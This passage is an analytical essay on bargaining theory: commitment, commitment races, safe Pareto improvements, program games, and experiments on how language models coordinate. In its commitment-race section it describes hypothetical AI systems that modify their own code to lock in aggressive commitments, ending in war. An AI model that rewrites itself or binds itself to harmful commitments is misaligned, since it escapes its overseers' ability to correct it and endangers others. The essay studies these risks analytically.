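Dutta lists work by Vincent Crawford (1982) and by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) among the studies that developed this idea without repeated rounds of bargaining. Simultaneous attempts to commit can clash. Suppose Ann and Bob will split 100 evenly unless one of them commits to taking all of it. Each attempt to commit succeeds half the time. If only one succeeds, that player gets everything, and if both succeed, neither gets anything. The table gives their average payoffs.

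| | Bob tries | Bob does not try |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann tries** | 37.5, 37.5 | 75, 25 |
| **Ann does not try** | 25, 75 | 50, 50 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try and a quarter of their deals fail. They predict each other correctly, so this is not an equilibrium selection problem. That problem returns if attempts always work and the players can choose how much to commit to. Each commitment is then a demand, and two players who commit simultaneously are playing the demand game.

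### A price for backing down

In Dutta's own model, two players each demand a share at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player either sticks to hers or backs down and accepts what the other's demand leaves her. Backing down brings an additional penalty that rises with the amount she concedes. For example, voters might punish a leader who backs down, or a negotiator might lose face. If both players stick, they make new demands in the next round, and the delay makes any deal worth less.

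Suppose backing down carries a penalty of 9 for every 1 conceded, and a deal loses a tenth of its value each round. If Ann and Bob were expected to settle on 80 for Ann and 20 for Bob, Bob could do better by demanding 20.5.

1. If Bob backed down from this demand, he would get 20 minus a cost of 4.5, or 15.5. Getting 20 in the next round is worth 18 to him now, so he will stick.
2. If Ann accepts his demand, she gets 79.5 minus 4.5, or 75. Getting 80 in the next round is worth only 72 to her now, so she accepts.

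Neither player can force the other away from an even split. A player who demanded more than 50 would need at least 0.56 extra to prefer waiting to backing down, but the other player would give way only if the extra were less than 0.5. With these numbers, the possible agreements run from 52.6-47.4 to 47.4-52.6. As the penalty for backing down rises, the range shrinks towards a single efficient division. Players with the same penalty and patience split evenly. If Ann's penalty is twice Bob's, she gets two thirds, so a weakness can be a strength, as Schelling argued.

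This result requires the equilibrium to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that after any history of failed rounds, the players never follow a path if both prefer one they would follow after some other history. Dutta thinks this is a natural assumption for negotiators who know each other well, but not the only reasonable one. Without it, the model also has equilibria in which the players make incompatible demands for several rounds before they agree. If backing down is impossible, rather than possible at a large loss, any efficient division can be an equilibrium outcome, and so can permanent disagreement.

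The renegotiation condition assumes some of the coordination that Ann and Bob lack, since it lets them rely on each other to abandon a wasteful equilibrium. The result also depends on how one modifies the demand game. Nash makes the players uncertain about which demands are compatible, which selects the division with the largest product of gains. Dutta lets players back down if they accept a penalty, which selects one of Kalai's proportional solutions, where the players' gains have a fixed ratio.

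Dutta illustrates the difference with 100 chips that are worth three dollars each to one player and one dollar each to the other. Nash's solution gives each player 50 chips. Dutta's limit, with equal patience and costs, gives 25 chips to the player who values them more and 75 to the other, so each gets 75 dollars' worth. If the costs of backing down are a known part of the game, the players have good reason to use Dutta's analysis. If the costs are only a device for choosing an equilibrium, each player still needs to know which device the other is using.

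### Racing to commit first

Commitments work best when one player makes hers first and the other sees it. In Chicken, a driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver notices in time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who choose actions entirely for their expected consequences. Such agents give in to a commitment if resisting it would leave them worse off, and they exploit others they expect to give in. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. Who commits first depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it chooses, rather than on clock time.

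If two agents commit in ignorance of each other, both may commit to not yielding. Kokotajlo adds that the race to commit first discourages thought, because each agent gains by committing earlier, when it knows less, even though all of them would benefit from learning more first.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but argues that AI systems could make devastating commitments more easily than people can, because they could alter their own code.

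Even a short delay in observing the other side can cause a clash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in that demand before either learns what the other has done.

### Refusing to respond

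An agent could try to escape the race by refusing to let the other's commitment influence it. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it received its current information. Suppose Ann is updateless and learns that Bob has committed to 60. A policy of giving in would have encouraged him to commit, so she may demand 60 anyway.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that updatelessness could prevent some foolish commitments. If an agent made an aggressive demand only because it had not thought of some impartial solution, it could revise the demand later. But updatelessness does not remove the incentive to ignore the other side's demands. If Ann and Bob both ignore each other's demands, they choose as if they did not know them, which is the same as playing simultaneous Chicken. Each insists on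 their own demand if they expect the other to give way, and the two may start with different expectations.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligent AI could resist this kind of pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now suggests only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between commitments from becoming a disaster.

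### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) suggests another way to limit the damage from small disagreements. In the ultimatum game, if Bob accepts everything Ann proposes, she has no reason to offer him much. If he rejects everything below what he considers fair, they will fail to agree even when their ideas of fairness differ by only a cent. Yudkowsky proposes that Bob always accept a fair offer, and accept an unfair one just rarely enough that Ann cannot gain by making it.

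Suppose Bob considers an even split fair, and Ann proposes to keep 60. He accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, so her expected payoff is slightly below 60 × 5/6 = 50. The same calculation applies to other offers.

| Ann keeps | Bob accepts | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Always | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | Just under 83% of the time | Just under 50 | About 33 |
| 70 | Just under 71% of the time | Just under 50 | About 21 |
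| 90 | Just under 56% of the time | Just under 50 | About 6 |

People tend to be harsher than this rule. In figures that Yudkowsky quotes, responders accepted $3 out of $10 only 45 per cent of the time, so a proposer who tried to keep $7 could expect $3.15 on average. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which restates the rule, points out that an unfair offer may be an honest mistake, so responders have a reason not to destroy everything the proposer hoped to gain.

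The rule would help when two players follow different bargaining theories. In the earlier example where only player 2 values money by its square root, player 1 received 66.7 under Nash's solution and 61.8 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If she proposes to keep 66.7 and player 2 considers 61.8 her fair share, he accepts with a probability just under 61.8/66.7, or about 93 per cent. They fail to agree in about 7 per cent of cases, whereas two inflexible players would fail every time.

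Some waste is hard to avoid, because Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can be fully efficient without giving agents a reason to lie about their preferences. Yudkowsky devised the rule after that proof, and he presents it as an informal suggestion without deriving it from a theory of rational choice.

DiGiovanni objected to policies of this kind in a 2023 post. Bob's rule deters Ann only if she adjusts her proposal to it. He chose the rule without regard to her policy so that she could not exploit him, and she may have chosen hers the same way. If she has already committed to keeping 60 because she expects most people to accept, his rule will make the deal fail one time in six without changing her proposal.

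### Programs that read each other

Agents can avoid exploitation without ignoring each other if they can make commitments that depend on one another. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before choosing an action. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) compares this to countries passing climate laws whose terms depend on other countries' laws.

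Players can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by submitting programs that read each other's code. In 1984, Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If Ann and Bob both submit it, they cooperate and get −1 each, with the payoffs used earlier. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at best −2. The same is true for Bob, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Requiring identical code is fragile, since two programs that do the same thing may differ by a single space. DiGiovanni notes that programs can also cooperate when each can prove that the other will.

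McAfee's program works because Ann and Bob both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they agree on what to aim for. In a bargaining problem, the players disagree about what to aim for, and conditional commitments create even more equilibria to choose from. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, summarise earlier results showing that players with suitable commitments can reach any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, provided that each gets at least what she could guarantee herself. In the full demand game, neither player can guarantee herself anything, so every division of the 100 can be an equilibrium outcome.

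DiGiovanni and colleagues use the Scheduling Game to illustrate the difficulty. Ann and Bob each have an AI assistant, and the assistants must agree on one of three times for a meeting. If they choose different times, there is no meeting.

| What the assistants choose | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
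| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Ann thinks Bob will probably submit a flexible program, which chooses slot 1 if her program is "always slot 1" and slot 2 otherwise. She has good reason to think so, because the flexible program gets Bob his favourite slot if her program chooses slot 2, and still gets him a meeting if hers is "always slot 1". Her best response is "always slot 1", which gives her 3.

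She may insist on slot 1 even if she isn't confident that he will be flexible. If she gives his flexible program probability *p*, and thinks he will otherwise submit "always slot 2", then "always slot 1" is worth 3*p* to her. Choosing slot 2 is worth 1 against either program, so she insists if *p* is above one third. Bob has the same belief about her and submits "always slot 2". The assistants choose different slots, and both players get 0.

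Ann and Bob had to write their programs before the programs could read each other. Each expected the other's program to respond to what it read, so each submitted a program that would act the same whatever it read. This is the same clash as between two updateless agents.

### Making conflict less costly

Players who cannot agree on a division might still agree to make failure less harmful, even if a direct compromise does not appeal to them. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two players in Chicken could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but neither will accept the toss if each already expects the other to swerve. Each also has a reason to exaggerate her confidence, because appearing sure supports her claim that the other should give way.

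In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes that help everybody, no matter how the players would otherwise have acted. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so by default both representatives raise one. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

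Before this happens, the countries can give their representatives new instructions.

1. Neither representative may raise an army.
2. If both demand the desert anyway, the representatives must treat the result as being as bad as war, although it is harmless.
3. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country gives the same ones.

The representatives now face a game with the same strategic structure as before, so they should demand the desert in exactly the cases where they would have demanded it with an army. The countries don't need to predict which cases those are. A harmless dispute replaces what would have been a war, and every other outcome is at least as good as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. Their argument assumes that representatives never choose an action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does,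 and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

A numerical example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld shows why the structure must stay the same. The original game is Chicken, except that player 2 can also concede, which always gives him a lower payoff than swerving.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

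Player 2 would never concede by choice. But if both players commit in advance to use that option and to make payments to each other, they can replace the original game with this one:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if player 1 dares and player 2 swerves in the new game, they carry out "dare" and "concede" in the original game, for payoffs of 8 and 0. Player 1 then gives 3 to player 2, leaving them with 5 and 3.

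Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which makes no outcome worse for anyone and leaves the players' incentives unchanged. In both games, a player should dare if she thinks the probability that the other will swerve is above five sixths. If both are 90 per cent sure that the other will swerve, they both dare and crash, but in the new game each loses 2 instead of 9. If they had changed only the crash payoff, from −9 to −2, daring would have been worthwhile above a probability of 60 per cent, and they might have crashed more often.

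Payments between the players cannot achieve this in ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, because every outcome except a crash already gives the players the largest possible total, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players could instead sell their potential losses to an outsider. Whenever both choose to dare, they would avoid the crash and pay the outsider a total of 24, as committed in advance. Each would still end up with −9, so their incentives would not change. If the outsider thinks each player will dare one time in six, this promise is worth 24/36, or two thirds. The players can split that price, so each gains a third whatever happens, assuming the sale does not affect how they play.

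A game can have many safe Pareto improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made improvements available more often but also tended to make choosing between them a harder bargaining problem. If the players cannot agree on one, they play the original game.

### Renegotiation, line by line

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask when each player would adopt such a fallback without a prior agreement. The players have definite beliefs about each other's programs, but those beliefs may be wrong. Each player puts her default, the program she would otherwise have submitted, inside a larger program that runs as follows.

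1. Check whether the other program also contains a renegotiation step.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Compare the outcomes that the two programs propose as a replacement. Each proposal must be at least as good for both players as the default outcome.
4. If the proposals are the same, play your part in the new outcome.
5. If they differ, play your part in the default outcome.
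6. If the other program has no renegotiation step, run your default against it.

Suppose the defaults in the Scheduling Game are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2". The players would miss each other, so their programs compare proposals. If both programs propose slot 3 whenever the defaults clash, the players meet in slot 3 and get 1 each instead of 0.

Adding the renegotiation step never hurts Ann if Bob's program treats hers no worse for including it, and the argument requires her to be certain of this. If his program does not renegotiate, or proposes something different, hers behaves as her default would have. If the proposals match, she does at least as well as she would have without the step. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that indifferent players choose to renegotiate.

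But two players who both renegotiate may still propose different replacements for the default outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on how the other program chooses its own set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Otherwise, the programs carry out the default outcome. The players can adjust their sets to offset any advantage the rule would give one of them, so choosing the rule need not start another conflict.

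### A guaranteed floor

DiGiovanni and colleagues use these sets to guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff she gets in any efficient outcome. This guarantee holds even if the players predict each other wrongly, whereas Rabin's talkers could guarantee themselves the same amount only in equilibrium. How much the guarantee helps depends on the game.

| Game | Each player's payoff if they clash | Each player's guaranteed floor |
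|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken, with the payoffs from the first section | −10 | −1 |
| 40/50/60 game | 0 | 40 |
| Full demand game | 0 | 0 |

The floor helps most when conflict is worse than complete surrender, as in Chicken. It doesn't help in the full demand game, where one efficient outcome gives everything to the other player.

To see how Ann gets her floor, suppose the programs would otherwise reach an outcome that gives someone less than their floor. Ann adds alternatives to her set that raise both players at least to their floors. These may give her more than hers, but they give Bob no more than his unless he was already above it. Adding them can't make her worse off, because the outcome stays the same if Bob's program accepts none of them and is at least as good for her if it accepts one. Bob can reason the same way, and if both add their alternatives, their sets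 must overlap at an outcome that gives each player at least their floor.

For this to work, Ann's set must depend on Bob's program. Suppose she could get a deal in the Scheduling Game worth 2 to her and 0.8 to Bob. If she always accepted an outcome worth 1 to each, the rule might pick that outcome instead, and she would get 1 instead of 2. So she adds that outcome to her set only when she would otherwise do worse.

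DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher floor is guaranteed. A simplified version of the proof uses the Scheduling Game, with lotteries between slots allowed. The efficient outcomes then give the players a total of 4, with at least 1 for each.

1. Ann is sure that Bob's program will accept any outcome that gives both players at least their floor and gives her no more than 2.9. The best she can hope for is 2.9, with 1.1 for Bob.
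2. She therefore accepts only outcomes that give Bob 1.1 or less. If she also accepted outcomes that were better for him, the rule might pick one of those.
3. Bob has the same belief about Ann, and accepts only outcomes that give her 1.1 or less.
4. Their sets overlap, but no outcome in the overlap gives either player more than 1.1.

If 2.9 were replaced with 2.99, they would get at most 1.01 each, so the result can be arbitrarily close to the floor. Each player's program is the best one given her beliefs, and neither expects punishment for renegotiating. The full proof shows that this can happen even if the programs renegotiate over many rounds and every round makes both players better off.

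### Reasons to refuse a fallback

The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may be too optimistic. If Bob knows that Ann's program will accept the floor whenever they would otherwise clash, he risks less by refusing deals that favour her. His program might therefore accept fewer outcomes than it would without the fallback. Ann could try to prevent this by offering the fallback only to programs that do not respond this way, but that would need a more complicated argument than the original.

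Even without such a response, a fallback that everyone expects can change the original demands. In the Scheduling Game, suppose both players know that a clash leads to slot 3. If Ann insists on slot 1, she gets 3 if Bob gives way and 1 if he does not. If she chooses slot 2, she gets 1 whatever he does. She never does worse by insisting, and neither does Bob, so both may insist every time and get a total of 2, although either of the first two slots would have given them a total of 4. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares Ann's programs while holding her beliefs about Bob's program fixed. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the problem by making representatives treat the harmless dispute as if it were war, but this works only if the instructions bind them.

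A player who expects to win without a fallback may also refuse to agree to one. DiGiovanni makes this objection to another of Yudkowsky's procedures, in which each side starts from the outcome it considers fair and then lists others that are increasingly bad for itself and slightly worse for the other side. The two sides settle where their lists meet. Suppose an AI system called Clippy is confident that another, called Friendly, would back down in an ordinary dispute. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know that the two of them can avoid the worst conflict and may demand more, so Clippy declines.

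Friendly could promise to demand no more if Clippy takes part than if it declines. To trust this promise, Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had declined, which may be harder than checking an ordinary commitment. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda warns that AI systems, or the people who oversee them, might lock in commitments that are incompatible with safe Pareto improvements. If both sides have already bound themselves to fight over any demand above 40, they can no longer agree to replace the fight with something less harmful.

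## Whether greater capability resolves the problem

Clippy was confident that Friendly would back down, so it declined a procedure that would have spared it the worst conflict. Many people who think about advanced AI expect more capable agents to overcome such problems. They reason that conflict hurts everyone involved, so agents that can foresee it should also be able to avoid it.

### The argument that capable agents will settle

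Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. When a deal fails, the players lose something that they could have divided so that each was better off.
2. Capable agents can see this before they act.
3. Capable agents who face the same kind of problem converge on the most effective way of solving it, and bargaining is such a problem.
4. Agents who bargain in the same way, and know that they do, make compatible demands.

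So capable agents settle.

The first two premises are easy to accept, but the argument depends mostly on the third and fourth. Ann and Bob both knew that they could divide the 100, and both still demanded 60.

There is a good case for the third. Engineers who have never met build similar bridges because some designs work better than others. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni criticises the argument but accepts that arbitrarily capable agents probably would converge on the most effective methods for many kinds of problem. Fair demands also have an advantage over aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. A common proposal is therefore that each agent should make a fair demand and reject unfair demands with a probability that rises with their unfairness, as in Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game.

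The agents would not need identical ideas of fairness if they used the procedure that Clippy declined, in which each side makes offers that are increasingly bad for itself. Each step reduces the payoff of the side that takes it more than it reduces the other's, so neither has a reason to start from an exaggerated claim. An agent that adopted a looser idea of fairness would do worse against exploiters. Yudkowsky, quoted by DiGiovanni, concludes that unless one side's idea of fairness is completely skewed, "you should be able to meet somewhere in the middle". If he is right, capable agents have a reason to adopt such a procedure, and their remaining differences will reduce their payoffs only slightly.

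### Why the best way to bargain depends on the other side

Better technology may solve problems posed by nature, but DiGiovanni points out that in bargaining the obstacle is another agent, which may be getting more capable too.

This is the basis of his objection to the third premise. Steel behaves the same way for every engineer, but the most effective way to bargain depends on the other party. Suppose three AI systems learn to play the 40/50/60 game, each with different counterparts. The table gives the average payoff from each demand.

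| Counterparts | Demanding 40 | Demanding 50 | Demanding 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% demand 40, 20% demand 60 | 40 | 40 | **48** |
| 10% demand 40, 80% demand 50, 10% demand 60 | 40 | **45** | 6 |
| 20% demand 40, 80% demand 60 | **40** | 10 | 12 |

Each system learns the best demand to make of the counterparts it trains with, and a more capable learner would learn the same demand sooner. If two systems that trained with counterparts like those in the first row then meet, each demands 60 and both get nothing.

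A capable system could recognize that its early counterparts were unusual and look for a strategy that works against everyone it might meet. That would help, but the system would then need probabilities for the different environments a stranger might have come from. Two systems could also disagree about these probabilities, and the earlier debate about common priors did not show that reason would make them agree.

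The fourth premise also has a difficulty, because agents can share a theory of rational choice and still make decisions differently. DiGiovanni points out that two such agents might model a dispute differently, notice different evidence about each other, or approximate their shared ideal in different ways. Each would then have less reason than an exact copy would to treat its own choice as a guide to the other's.

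Some people expect competition to favour agents who reason as if their choices determined what similar agents choose, because such agents would cooperate with each other and prosper. DiGiovanni replies that an agent who considers only what its actions cause can commit in advance to any policy that would benefit it, so it need not fall behind. He adds that some forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, select for this kind of reasoning.

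Even if arbitrarily capable agents would eventually converge, AI systems could become powerful enough to fight over high stakes well before then.

Despite these objections, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because aggressive demands are risky and evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric kinds of fairness. But he thinks high confidence is unwarranted, because the range of possible minds is wide and some agents may think the chance to exploit others is worth the risk of a fight.

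The point about evolution helps only partly in the demand game. If everybody in a population demands 50, each gets 50, and a newcomer who demands anything else does worse. But in the mixed population described earlier, where two-thirds demand 40 and the rest demand 60, a newcomer who demands 50 does worse than everyone else. The fair demand therefore cannot spread from a small start, although everyone would be better off if it did.

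### When one player predicts better than the other

Greater capability might also help more directly, by letting agents predict each other. Suppose Ann can predict Bob's demand perfectly and always makes the best response to it. Then they always reach a deal. But if Bob knows this about her, he demands 60 and she gets 40. He would have found it harder to get 60 from a player he knew couldn't predict his demand.

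Bob has the same incentive when he is unsure whether Ann will adapt to his demand or insist on 60 herself. He should insist if he thinks she is more than two-thirds likely to adapt, so insisting becomes more advantageous as good predictors become more common.

Ann therefore has a reason to stop responding to what she predicts, or to persuade Bob that she has stopped. If Bob does the same, they again choose without regard to each other, much like the agents in a commitment race. Better prediction on one side can prevent failure as long as that side is willing to take less, but it doesn't give either side a reason to do so.

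### What developers build in

AI systems will also bring expectations their developers gave them. Suppose two companies each build a system to play Chicken repeatedly, and both companies think taking turns is fair. Each system learned among partners who let it go first, so it drives on in odd rounds and swerves in even ones. When the two systems meet, they crash in every odd round and both swerve in every even one. With the payoffs used earlier, each averages −5 a round, whereas each would have averaged 0 if they had taken turns.

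The companies in this example agree about fairness, but they could disagree. If 100 chips are worth three dollars each to one player and one dollar each to the other, a system that aims for the largest total earnings would give all 100 to the first player. A system that aims for equal earnings would give the first player 25 and the second 75. If the first player's system aims for the largest total and the second player's aims for equality, they demand 175 chips between them. Both norms have respectable defenders, and the deal can fail even if neither system is selfish.

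Developers also influence their systems' prior beliefs, often without meaning to. In a neural network, a belief about how often strangers give way may be a by-product of training that is hard to find by inspection. Two systems with the same goals and equal skill could each behave sensibly in every test their own developers run, and still clash when they meet.

### Language models with nothing to disagree about

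Experiments on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, give some evidence about whether capability has brought convergence so far. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that other researchers had already put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and reported the results in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. Players choose any option in the "pick" version of each question, while in the "coordinate" version they score only if a partner chooses the same one.

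The results use an index of how often two randomly drawn answers match. Random choice would give a score of 1, and higher scores mean more agreement. The table compares people with two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, pick** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, coordinate** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, pick** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
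| **Nottingham, coordinate** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models match each other well, but almost as often when they haven't been asked to match. People rarely agree when they simply pick an answer, and agree much more when they try to match. Most of the models' success therefore seems to come from similar habits, and little from thinking about a partner. Some similarity was to be expected, because each family's answers came from only two or three models that answered every question many times.

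The contrast is especially clear in one question, where the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People scored 1.46 when picking and 4.33 when coordinating, because they converged on money. The models scored 2.8 when picking and 2.71 when coordinating, and their most common choice when coordinating was chocolate.

Aharon and colleagues also varied how much two of the models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, reasoned before answering. More reasoning did not improve coordination, and sometimes reduced it. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which the experimenters had shuffled. When they told it to think like someone from Nottingham and gave it a list of years, it often chose 1978, when the local football club won the league. Other models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number on the list, while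 people tended to choose 2000.

Reasoning can hinder coordination in this way because a clever player finds more reasons to choose each option. But this finding comes from only two models, and other models or tasks could give different results.

### Copies and strangers

If models coordinate successfully because they have similar habits, they should do better with models from their own family than with others. Aharon and colleagues found that restricting the comparison to a single model family did substantially raise the index. When they mixed answers from people and GPT-oss-120B in the coordination task, the index was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

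*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on games in which the players share every payoff. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. They gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without affecting the payoff, or she can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which reduces the payoff by 5. She can also end the game for a reward of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

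A light would be a perfect signal if Alice and Bob both knew what it meant, but "on" could as easily mean cat as dog. If Bob will act on the light, and Alice thinks he will read it her way with probability *p*, then using it has an expected payoff of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10, while removing the wall guarantees 5. She should use the light only if *p* is above three quarters, and two strangers have no reason to be that confident.

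Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat. It noted in its reasoning that neither meaning was better, but decided that its choice was the usual one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite reading "the natural convention" and guessed dog.

Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with copies of itself, because they all had the same habit. That did not work for GPT-5.2. It removed the wall in about 75 per cent of trials, but in only about 5 per cent when the experimenters told it that its partner was an identical copy. In those trials it acted as though copies would share a convention, although it had none. It turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

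More capable models did not reliably do better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often but made some smaller models remove it less often. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol also removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs to play for them. Many relied on alphabetical order and paired "cat" with "on" and "dog" with "off". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order would also give a different answer in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). In another game, players could match either on a lever that paid 1.01 or on a lever marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better payoff, Claude Opus 4.5 chose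 the arrow in all six runs, and the other models switched between the two.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report better results for models playing copies of themselves in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They told 13 models that each was playing a copy of itself once, without communication. Their score is 0 for the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest total payoff, 1 for the best possible total, and −1 for the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 1 in five of seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four kinds and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the others, which included the Battle of the Sexes.

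Several smaller models did well when two copies of the same model had to choose the same action and badly when the copies had to choose different ones. Three of Google's Gemma models scored below −0.5 in games that reward different choices, because both copies kept choosing the same action. Size did not predict success among the smaller models.

A high score in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that the copies cooperated. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in that game, so the score does not measure how well they choose between equilibria. The games in which copies must act differently are more informative. Identical reasoners with identical information could only randomise with the same probabilities, so GPT-5.6 Luna's copies must have used some difference between them, perhaps in their player numbers or payoffs. Sinishaw and colleagues told every model about its partner, so their results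 do not show how much that knowledge helped.

### Language models with different interests

Fewer experiments involve a real conflict of interest. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had older models play the Battle of the Sexes for ten rounds. When both players chose the same option, the one who preferred it earned 10 points and the other earned 7. Against a partner that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose its favourite every time. They matched in half the rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by following the pattern.

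Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern in the other player's moves, and found that an inability to predict those moves did not explain its behaviour. It coordinated better when they asked it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Several generations of models have since replaced GPT-4, and its failure was an ordinary mistake that a competent player with the same forecast would not make.

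Other tests gave varied results. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), which also used a repeated Battle of the Sexes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up coordinating almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that messages between models helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Battle of the Sexes, where GPT-4o's coordination improved markedly without them. That comparison used fewer runs, but it fits the earlier finding that two-way talk helps less when each side can argue for the outcome it prefers.

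Aharon and colleagues also included a bargaining game. Two players see valuable discs on a board and separately assign each disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. The models played against recorded choices by students.

| Player facing the students' choices | Its own payoff | The students' payoff | Total |
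|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 | 60.6 |
| A rule that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |

Two students playing each other had a total of 51.5. The larger model earned no more for itself than the smaller one, but it avoided many disputes that would have reduced its partner's earnings. More reasoning again made little difference, with the two models' average total at 53.1 for low reasoning effort, 55.1 for medium and 53.6 for high. The rule in the last row involves no reasoning about the partner, but it did better than either model because many students also used distance as a guide. Since the partners were recordings of people, the experiment does not show how two AI systems would bargain with each other.

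The largest study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 25 models and 38 games. Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and Affonso reads this narrow range as convergence. But the score is the share of rounds in which the players' choices matched, averaged over games that include matching pennies, where one player wants to avoid a match and two ideal players would match only half the time. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as always choosing the same option, so their scores do not show that they can coordinate with each other.

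Affonso's games include the Nash demand game with a sum of 100. When different models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent. Even two demands of 51 exceed the sum by only 2, but averages can hide failures. Two players who each demand 30 half the time and 70 the other half average 50, yet a quarter of their deals fail if they choose independently. At the low end, two players who demand 32 leave 36 unclaimed. These matches covered only 16 models, most of them cheaper ones, and the paper's trial counts are inconsistent, with 54,560 for this part of the study and 51,906 for the whole.

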